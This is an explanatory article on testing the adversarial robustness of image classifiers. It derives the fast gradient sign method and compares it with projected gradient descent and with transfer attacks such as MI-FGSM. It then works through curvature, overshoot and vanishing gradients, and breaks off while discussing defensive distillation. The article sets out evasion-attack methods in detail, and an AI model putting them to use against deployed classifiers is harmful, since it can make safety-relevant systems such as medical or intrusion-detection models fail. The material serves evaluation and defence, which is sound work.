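# One-Step Attacks as a Test of Adversarial Robustness: What They Measure and What They Miss

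## What is a one-step attack, and what does a robustness test measure?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. An input changed in this way that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial example. Most research on robustness concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In images, the change is often too faint for a person to see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes making adversarial examples as an evasion attack, meaning an attack on a trained model. Researchers have known about the problem in neural networks for more than a decade, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still describe it as unsolved in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

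Researchers usually test a model's robustness by attacking it and counting the answers that stay correct. A one-step attack, the simplest kind, computes one gradient and changes the input once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the best-known example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A multi-step attack makes many smaller changes and recomputes the gradient after each.

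### The setting

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Photographs from the ImageNet collection are commonly used at 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 numbers. We write x for this list and y for the correct class.

The loss, L(x, y), is a number that measures how badly the model does on one input. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

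The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written g or ∇ₓL, to choose how to change the input. The gradient has one entry per value in x, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as the i-th input value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes this one.

The test has to limit the change, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the whole picture. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the test allows to any single input value. The permitted inputs fill a box centred on x, called an L∞ or max-norm ball. On CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255, as Salvatore and colleagues note, which is eight levels up or down on the 255-level scale of ordinary digital images. The budget does not limit how many values change, so all 3,072 may change at once. It must be small enough for the correct class to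 stay correct. With pixel values between 0 and 1, accuracy means nothing at a budget above 0.5, because the attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out about an earlier evaluation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters or gradients. One black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the change on a different model and applies it to the target. This works because different models often make mistakes on the same altered inputs. Robustness tests are mostly white-box, since the tester usually owns the model and wants to measure its worst-case performance.

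Adversarial training, the main defence, trains a model on adversarial examples that the developer makes against it. The model changes as it learns, so the developer has to make new examples at every stage.

### Robust accuracy is a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly as they stand. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point of the box. If f(x) is the class that the model picks for x, an input counts towards robust accuracy only when

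f(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

A single misclassified point anywhere in the box disqualifies the input. Accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures, by contrast, is an average over changes that were not chosen to cause errors. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) uses the complement of robust accuracy, called robust error, which is the share of inputs with at least one misclassified point in the box. Because leaving the input unchanged is permitted, robust error is never below ordinary error, and robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. The two errors are equal when ε is zero.

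Checking every point is out of the question. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 settings, from eight levels down to eight levels up, the box contains roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ distinct images. Nor is there a general shortcut. The computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. (Purely linear classifiers, discussed below, are an exception.)

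So testers search the box instead, and an attack is a method of searching. If the search finds a point inside the box that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on that point. If the search finds nothing, either the model is robust there or the attack was too weak to find an error that exists (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*), and the tester cannot tell which from the failed search alone.

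Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack turns 300 of those into errors. Accuracy under attack is 60%, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a second attack breaks 250 of the remaining 600, the upper bound drops to 35%, and the true value could still be anywhere from zero to 35%. Further attacks can lower the bound but never raise it, provided the tester counts an image as broken once any attack succeeds. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) say in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that stronger attacks give a tighter bound but usually take more computation.

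The online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes three ways to estimate or bound the worst-case loss. Gradient-based search gives a value that the worst case must at least reach, exact combinatorial methods give the worst case itself, and convex relaxations (easier problems that stand in for the real one) give a value that it cannot exceed. Only the exact methods and the relaxations can prove that an input is safe, but they take a lot of compute and the guarantees can be loose. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks defended models, reports only the upper bounds on robust accuracy that come from attacks, on the ground that these are typically much tighter than the guarantees.

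### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

A white-box attacker would like to solve this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

For a neural network the loss is a complicated, curved function of the input, and no formula gives the answer. FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation at x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

and d is the number of input values. The first term does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. Each δᵢ appears in exactly one term of that sum, and each limit concerns exactly one δᵢ. The attacker can therefore choose every δᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Putting the choices together gives

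δ = ε · sign(g), and so x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁ for short.

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, so the attack ends at a corner of the box and tests only one of the 2³⁰⁷² corners that a box in 3,072 dimensions has.

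The best step uses the sign of the gradient because the limit on δ is a box. Chan (2020), in lecture notes from Purdue University, solves the same linearised problem with a limit on the straight-line length of δ, and the best step is then ε·g/‖g‖₂, directly along the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general rule that the predicted rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For the box, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values found above.

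### Why tiny changes add up

The sum ‖g‖₁ has as many terms as the input has values, and this is how an invisible change can have a large effect. Take an image with 150,528 values, a mean absolute gradient of 0.001 and a budget of 0.007. (Goodfellow and colleagues used this budget in their best-known demonstration, on the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, where it matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image.) The predicted rise is

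0.007 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 1.05.

A rise of 1.05 in cross-entropy loss divides the probability of the correct class by about 2.9. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 90% would now give it about 31%, which is low enough that the model could predict another class.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect by comparison. If each value is equally likely to move up or down by ε, the terms mostly cancel. The predicted change is zero on average, and if every gradient entry is 0.001 in size, the change typically has a magnitude of 0.007 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.003, nearly 400 times smaller than the FGSM figure. An experiment in the 2014 paper is consistent with this. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs at a budget of 0.25. Training with random ±ε noise left the error at 86.2%, while training on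 FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. The networks were small by later standards, and the 17.9% error was measured only against FGSM.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in networks at the start of training, the attack's effect grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier described the growth as proportional to n, because the attack raises the output of a linear unit by εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight. But standard practice gives units with more inputs smaller starting weights, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, so εmn grows only as √n. An ImageNet-sized input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 input, so the corrected rule predicts an effect 7 times as large, rather than 49 times. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the pattern persisted after training but faded under strong regularisation, meaning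 penalties that keep the gradients small. The mean gradient of 0.001 in the example above therefore cannot be carried over to other image sizes.

### When one step is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for logistic regression, and the steps below follow their argument. Let the class label y be +1 or −1, and let the model's score be s = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sign of s determines the predicted class. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which falls steadily as ys rises.

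The quantity ys serves as the margin, which in general is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. A margin below zero means an error. To lower ys as far as possible, an attacker must make y(w·δ) as negative as possible. By the same one-value-at-a-time argument, the best choice is δ = −ε·y·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. FGSM makes exactly this move, because the gradient of the loss is always a negative multiple of y·w. The predicted rise in the loss, ε‖g‖₁, is still an approximation because the loss is curved. But the direction of the step is the same at every point of the box, so recomputing the gradient along the way would not change the attack.

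In the experiment, the model had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the same images after one FGSM step at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. People can still read the altered digits easily because the original images are almost purely black and white. The step is exact here, so no other attack within the same ε limit could lower the remaining 1% accuracy, which is therefore the robust accuracy.

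With three or more classes, a single step along the sign of the cross-entropy gradient may miss the worst case, even if the model is linear. Each incorrect class has its own best attack direction, and the gradient mixes these directions, weighted by the model's probabilities. To find the exact worst case, the tester takes one signed step for each incorrect class and keeps the most damaging one.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they behave linearly enough for the step to work. They argued that designers choose components that are easy to train, and that such components are linear over wide ranges. Their 2014 results supported this idea for undefended models. Besides the MNIST figures, they reported that one step at ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15% on a CIFAR-10 network. How well the linear approximation holds across the whole box depends on the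 model and the budget, so people running a robustness test cannot assume that it holds.

### Step-LL and projected gradient descent

FGSM pushes the input away from its correct class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also used a one-step attack that pulls the input towards a wrong class, namely the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. This is the one-step least-likely-class method, or Step-LL:

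x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL)), where y_LL is the least likely class for x.

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss computed as if y_LL were the right answer. The derivation is otherwise the same. Step-LL never uses the true label, and this difference matters when a model has trained on such attacks. Kurakin and colleagues call the output of any of these methods a "candidate" adversarial image. The word is useful because the model may still classify the image correctly.

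The standard multi-step attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from optimisation, where one usually descends; here the attacker climbs the loss.) It starts from a random δ₀ inside the box and repeats

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δₜ, y)), −ε, +ε).

Here α is the step size. The clip operation, which is the projection in the name, moves any value past the budget back to the limit. With a single step, α = ε, and x as the starting point, the formula reduces to FGSM.

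The important addition is that the attacker recomputes the gradient after each small step and can change direction if the slope has changed. This only helps if the steps are small compared with the box, but there must be enough of them to cross it. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model using attacks with seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 255-level scale. The steps add up to 14, so a value that first moved in the wrong direction had some room to turn back. Without the projection, it could also have left the box, where an error doesn't count against robust accuracy.

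The random start helps because a curved loss can have many separate peaks inside one box, and where the climb begins affects which peak it reaches. Kurakin and colleagues' multi-step version of FGSM always began at the clean image, while PGD can begin anywhere in the box. A tester can also rerun PGD from another random point, called a random restart, and count the input as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. They found many distinct peaks with very similar loss values, and took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would rarely find inputs with much higher loss.

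That evidence is one reason PGD became a standard baseline, and it was still one when Doldo and colleagues wrote in 2025. But PGD is still a search, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have missed isolated higher peaks. Nor does the formula guarantee that PGD will break every input that FGSM breaks, since the two can end at different points of the box. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as accuracy under FGSM is, though usually a much tighter one.

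## Why are robustness tests run with a single step?

Testers use FGSM mainly because it takes less computation than PGD, though PGD usually gives the tighter bound. FGSM is also easy to write and has only one setting. For a time, one-step examples were also the better choice for attacking a model whose gradients the attacker could not compute.

### Counting the gradients

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the model to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input. FGSM needs one gradient per image, plus one more forward pass to check whether the model misclassifies the altered image. PGD needs a gradient at every step of every restart, so 10 restarts of 50 steps each take up to 500 gradients per image.

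Testing a model on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 10,000 gradients with FGSM and up to 5 million with PGD. At 1,000 gradients a second, the FGSM test takes 10 seconds and the PGD test takes up to about 83 minutes.

Five million is an upper limit, because the tester can stop working on an image as soon as the attack succeeds. Checking for an error takes almost no extra computation, since the forward pass at each step also gives the model's predicted class. The tester can also skip any image that the model misclassifies before the attack.

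How much computation this saves depends on the model. Suppose a model with no defence classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 images correctly, and PGD breaks each of them after about 10 gradients. The test then takes about 90,000 gradients, only ten times as many as FGSM needs on the same images. Now suppose a defended model also classifies 9,000 images correctly, but 5,000 of them survive the attack. Each survivor requires the full 500 gradients, so the test takes more than 2.5 million. PGD therefore requires the most computation on models that resist it, which are the models where a tester most needs a strong attack.

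Researchers who are short of compute often run a smaller test. *AutoAttack* is a standard collection of four attacks, and its gradient-based attacks normally take 100 steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced version that uses 40 steps and a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and leaves out one attack. The first two changes cut the number of gradients to a tenth. The paper's justification is that vulnerable images are often misclassified within a few steps, while extra steps rarely break the others. This is reasonable, but a shorter attack can still miss errors that a longer one would find, so the reported robust accuracy may be too high. Using 2,500 images instead of 10,000 also adds sampling error, with a standard error of about one percentage point when accuracy is near 50%. FGSM reduces computation much further by taking only one step.

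### Where a cheap test is useful

Single-step tests can be used to check a model's robustness while it trains. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one ordinary pass through the training set takes 50,000 gradients. Running FGSM on 10,000 images after each pass adds 10,000 gradients, or a fifth more. A single PGD test on the same number of images, with 50 steps and 10 restarts, could take as many as 5 million gradients, the equivalent of 100 training passes.

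Goodfellow and colleagues used a check of this kind in 2014 to decide when to stop training a network on MNIST. The error on clean validation images (images held out of training to monitor progress) had levelled off, but the error on FGSM versions of those images was still changing, so they used the FGSM error to choose the stopping point. They then retrained the network on all 60,000 training images. Five training runs gave an average error of 0.782% on clean test images. Choosing a stopping point is a more modest use of FGSM error than measuring robustness. The check is riskier when the model also trains on one-step examples, because it may learn to resist only that kind of attack.

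Computing time matters even more when researchers compare many models or settings. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,500 combinations of medical image dataset, source model, target model, attack and budget, with FGSM as the single-step baseline. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) uses FGSM, PGD and random noise on four image datasets. FGSM also works on data other than images. *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome* uses it to compare all of its deep-learning models, which classify maps of connections in the brain.

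FGSM also saves computation when a test covers several budgets. The gradient at the clean input does not depend on ε, so a tester can compute it once and reuse it for every budget. Testing 50 models on 10,000 images at five budgets takes 500,000 gradients, plus the forward passes that check the results. PGD has to start again for each budget, and could take 1.25 billion gradients if it uses 500 per image each time. At 1,000 gradients a second, FGSM's gradients would take about eight minutes and PGD's about two weeks.

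The resulting ranking may be wrong, because the upper bound on robust accuracy from FGSM can be looser for one model than for another. If model A scores 60% under FGSM and model B scores 55%, model A could still have a robust accuracy of 20% and model B one of 45%.

FGSM is more dependable for screening out weak models, because the errors it finds are real. If accuracy under FGSM is 5%, robust accuracy is at most 5%, and a tester can reject the model without running a stronger attack. A high score only means that the model should go on to the next test. Screening with FGSM first is particularly useful for large models, where each gradient takes more computation. On the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, the same PGD test could take 25 million gradients.

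Another quick way to screen models is the Robustness Diagnostic Index, which measures how well a model separates the classes in its internal features and requires no attack. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that computes the index before running any computationally intensive attack. Talluri reports that the index is about 30 times faster than PGD and that its rankings agree with those of AutoAttack, with a Kendall rank correlation of at least 0.81. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that the two methods put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. However, the original study of the index covered only convolutional networks, and Talluri lists its use on other architectures as an open problem.

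FGSM is also a convenient first baseline because it has few settings to adjust. The tester chooses ε, and the attack always starts from the clean image, so two laboratories that test the same model on the same images with the same ε should get nearly the same result. With PGD, the tester also has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts, and poor choices weaken the attack.

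FGSM is simple enough to program from a short description. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), each AI agent received a medical prediction model, patient data and a written specification, and had to program four security tests, including FGSM as the main gradient-based test. Two of the three AI models completed all 18 of their runs correctly, and the third completed 11.

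In the audit, Eniolade strengthened some of the medical models by training them on FGSM examples, then used FGSM again to measure their robustness. Better scores on that test do not show that the models would resist a different attack. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately simple comparison meant to be accessible to students, uses both FGSM and PGD to avoid relying on a single attack.

### Early results and current guidance

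Until 2014, the usual way to find adversarial examples was L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that was too slow to use throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that one gradient was often enough, which gave researchers good reason to take one-step tests seriously. Their attack produced error rates of 89.4% on MNIST (ε = 0.25) and 87.15% on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.1) in maxout networks, where each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The networks' average confidence was 97.6% on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 they assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the incorrect labels.

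A stronger attack could have added little to these results, because robust accuracy could be no higher than 10.6% in the first case and 12.85% in the second. But both networks were undefended, and the MNIST budget was about eight times the 8/255 that researchers now commonly use on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is harder to compare, because Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled the image values to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

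In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST describes FGSM as an "efficient method" for making adversarial examples with a single iteration of gradient descent, but does not recommend it as a sufficient test. NIST warns that researchers have a history of testing defences against relatively weak attacks, and that stronger attacks have later broken those defences. It calls for strong attacks adapted to the defence being tested. NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary, so they do not oblige anyone to run a particular test.

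Software toolkits have also removed one practical reason for stopping at FGSM. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes experiments that used a single library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, to run FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps from the clean input. With ready-made code for all three, adding PGD mostly takes extra computing time. The paper also cites earlier advice to use strong iterative attacks in addition to FGSM.

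It is unclear how many recent papers test with FGSM alone. Eniolade calls it the most widely used method of adversarial evaluation but gives no count. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* cites a survey of medical imaging that found frequent use of FGSM, PGD and iterative FGSM, also without a number. Individual examples are easy to find and show that the practice continues. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) uses FGSM to test models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices, and describes it as a widely used technique for evaluating robustness.

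### One-step examples as transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one model, the source, and uses it against another, the target. The attack that fools the source most often may not fool the target most often, because attacks differ in how many of their errors carry over.

Kurakin and colleagues studied this on ImageNet in 2016 with four undefended models. Two were standard copies of Inception v3, a convolutional network, with different random starting weights. The others were an Inception v3 with a different activation function and an Inception v4. The team altered 1,000 images at a budget of 16/255, using FGSM and two iterative attacks of 20 steps each. The iterative attacks were the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely-class method, which repeats Step-LL in small steps.

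FGSM examples transferred from one standard Inception v3 model to the other 56% of the time, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class method. The rates from Inception v3 to Inception v4 were 47%, 33% and 9%. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step methods were the best choice for black-box attacks.

These rates count only the examples that fooled the source model, meaning that it classified the clean image correctly and the altered image incorrectly. This matches the case where an attacker checks each image on the source and sends only the successful ones to the target. An attack can therefore have a high transfer rate even if it fools the source on relatively few images.

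Kurakin and colleagues also reported the target's error rate on all the altered images. Between the two standard copies of Inception v3, it was 52% for FGSM, 51% for the basic iterative method and 32% for the iterative least-likely-class method. FGSM's ten-point lead over the basic iterative method shrinks to one point on this measure because the iterative method fooled the source more often (the source's error rate was 78%, against 65% under FGSM). These rates also include ordinary mistakes. An undefended Inception v3 misclassified about 22% of clean ImageNet images, so the least-likely-class attack raised the target's error by only about ten points.

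Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks may overfit to the source model. Each new gradient lets the attack exploit finer details of the source's loss that another model may not share. A single large step relies on the slope at the clean image, which similar models are more likely to have in common.

Later researchers looked for ways to keep the benefits of several steps without this overfitting. The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients:

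mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁, with m₀ = 0.

The attack then moves each input value according to the sign of mₜ₊₁. The number μ controls how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 1, a common setting listed in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), all the gradients count equally. A direction that appears in many gradients adds up, while one that keeps changing sign tends to cancel out.

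Another approach is to vary the input. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient, so the attack depends less on exact pixel positions. VMI-FGSM adds a correction based on gradients at random points near the current image.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under shared settings. The attacks below used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 as the source, with ten steps for the iterative methods. The success rates count every altered image, whether or not it fooled the source. The last column averages the results for seven undefended targets, three of them convolutional networks and four vision transformers or related designs.

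| Attack | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Average of seven targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| MI-FGSM with DIM | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 31.9% | 54.6% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

FGSM still beat the basic iterative method on all seven targets, so the 2016 finding holds for plain iteration. But MI-FGSM beat FGSM on all seven as well, and the newer attacks did far better. MEF looks for regions where the loss stays high at nearby points too, so that a small difference between models is less likely to undo the error. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes the attack. FGSM is therefore no longer the best choice for a transfer attack on an undefended model, at least in this setting.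 (Adversarially trained targets are much harder to fool, and *RobustBlack* puts the success rate of MI-FGSM against them below 16%.)

Curl and colleagues found almost no difference between attacks when they transferred examples between medical image classifiers. Every attack that used a single source model, including FGSM, had a success rate between 80.5% and 81.4%. These figures are weak evidence about the attacks because they used models trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them on the medical images, and counted every misclassified altered image as a success. The models may have misclassified many of those images without any attack, which would hide differences between the methods.

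Attacks that transfer better usually need more computation. MI-FGSM with ten steps needs ten gradients per image. VMI-FGSM typically samples 20 nearby points at each step, which brings the total to about 210. This is manageable for an attacker who needs only a few successful images, but for a tester with thousands of images and dozens of models, it adds back much of the computation that FGSM avoids.

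## When does one gradient step fall short of the worst case?

When the loss curves, its slope at the clean image may be a poor guide to its values elsewhere in the box. A simple bound shows how far curvature can make FGSM fall short of the worst case, and small examples show how this happens.

### How curvature weakens the guarantee

The linear approximation stops at the first term of a Taylor expansion. The next term describes curvature:

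L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is the rate at which gᵢ changes as the j-th input value rises, and δᵀHδ is the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs (i, j).

Suppose the curvature of the loss lies between −λ and λ in every direction at every point of the box, meaning that all eigenvalues of H lie in that range. The error of the linear approximation is then at most ½λ‖δ‖₂², where ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes. If each of the n input values changes by at most ε, that sum is at most nε², so the error is at most ½λnε² anywhere in the box.

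FGSM's corner has the highest linear estimate in the box, L(x, y) + ε‖g‖₁. The true loss there is at least this estimate minus ½λnε², and the true loss at the worst point is at most the same estimate plus ½λnε². Subtracting one from the other gives

maximum loss − FGSM's loss ≤ λnε².

The predicted rise, ε‖g‖₁, grows in proportion to ε, but the possible shortfall, λnε², grows with ε². The ratio of the possible shortfall to the predicted rise is r = λnε/‖g‖₁, so doubling ε doubles r. For r below 2, FGSM achieves at least (1 − r/2)/(1 + r/2) of the largest possible rise. This lower bound is 82% at r = 0.2 and 67% at r = 0.4, and it reaches zero at r = 2.

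For the ImageNet-sized image used earlier, with a mean absolute gradient of 0.001 and a budget of 0.007, r equals 7λ. The guarantee no longer holds once λ reaches about 0.29, or about 0.064 if the budget is 8/255.

The bound can be very pessimistic because it assumes that the whole step runs along the most curved direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large in networks trained on CIFAR-10, but that the gradient tends to point towards the most curved direction. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.43 over 1,000 test images, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. A step that follows the gradient therefore tends to go where the linear estimate is least reliable. This does not always weaken the attack, since a loss that curves upwards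 along the step rises by more than FGSM predicts.

Finding a value for λ is harder than using it. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The class scores of such a network are linear within each of many small regions, so their Hessian is zero there. But the gradient jumps at the borders between regions, so no finite λ covers the whole box. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much the gradient changes over a short but finite distance. For networks with smooth activation functions, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses only the network's weights to derive a limit on the curvature of the difference between two class scores. That limit holds for every input, so it may be far above the curvature near any particular image.

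### Overshoot

FGSM always moves the full distance ε, and can jump straight over an error. Take an input with a single value, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m(δ) = 0.2 − δ + δ².

With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the attacker can minimize the margin instead of maximizing the loss. The margin's slope at δ = 0 is −1, so FGSM steps in the positive direction, to δ = 1.

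| δ | Linear estimate of the margin | True margin |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | −0.55 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The linear estimate of the margin at δ = 1 is −0.8, which predicts a misclassification, but the true margin is back at 0.2 and the input is still classified correctly. An attack that takes steps of 0.25 reaches δ = 0.5 on its second step and finds a misclassification there. The second derivative is 2, so the bound allows the linear estimate at δ = 1 to be off by up to ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which equals the actual error.

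The model misclassifies this input when δ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so FGSM fails with a budget of 1 but would succeed with a budget of 0.5. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore rise as the budget grows, although robust accuracy never can, because a larger box contains every point of the smaller one.

The tester can correct overshoot by trying several shorter steps along the same line, each of which requires only one extra forward pass and no new gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) did this for FGSM by searching for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded.

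### A misleading local slope

In other cases the step goes in the wrong direction, and no choice of length can help. Let the margin be

m(δ) = 0.2 − 0.1δ + 0.5δ³, again with δ between −1 and 1.

The margin's slope at δ = 0 is −0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.6, three times its original value. The model misclassifies only at the other end of the box, from δ = −1 to about −0.83, and the margin at δ = −1 is −0.2.

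Small steps from the clean input don't find them either. The steps stall near δ = 0.26, where the slope is zero and the margin is still 0.18. To reach the error, the attacker would have to move in the negative direction, where the margin rises from 0.2 to about 0.217 at δ = −0.26 before it starts to fall, so a method that only lowers the margin will not get there.

A random start can land on the far side of the hump. Any starting point below −0.26 leads down to δ = −1, so one random start finds the error about 37% of the time, which is the share of the box these points fill. At least one of five independent starts finds it about 90% of the time, and at least one of ten about 99%. In an image with thousands of values, the starting points that lead to an error could fill a far larger or smaller share of the box, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how many restarts a real test needs.

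*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* searches over ε and gives some evidence that direction matters in real networks. On an undefended Inception v3, both FGSM and its iterative version found some wrong class for all 1,000 ImageNet images. When the attack had to reach a particular wrong class, FGSM succeeded in only 2% of average cases, compared with 99% for the iterative version. Overshoot probably doesn't explain this gap, because FGSM could use whatever step length worked best. However, reaching a particular wrong class is harder than what robustness tests normally require. FGSM's success when any wrong class counted shows that a poor direction is often good enough against an undefended network.

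### Vanishing gradients

In exact arithmetic, FGSM would work as well with a tiny gradient as with a large one. But when a model is confident, the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at a margin m is −1/(1 + e^m), which is about −0.0025 at a margin of 6 and −2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps roughly seven significant digits, so once the margin passes about 17, the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1.

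The gradient has one part that lowers the correct class's score and another that raises the wrong classes' scores. The first part is proportional to one minus the correct class's probability, so it disappears when that probability rounds to one. The second part remains until the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, at margins near 100. Between these two points, FGSM may get some signs wrong because the first part is missing. At larger margins, every entry of the gradient is zero and so is its sign, so FGSM returns the clean image and the tester counts it as having survived an attack.

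Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced this situation through the network's last layer. That layer, the softmax, divides the class scores by a number T, the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second at the same temperature, and then runs the second at T = 1. Suppose the second network was trained at T = 100 and learned to give the correct one of two classes a probability of 88%. Its scores divided by 100 then differ by about 2, so at T = 1, where the softmax uses the scores undivided, they differ by about 200.

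*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) tested defensive distillation against FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The attack's success rate was 88.03% on the undefended network and below 1.5% on a network distilled at temperature T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that distillation mitigated the attack.

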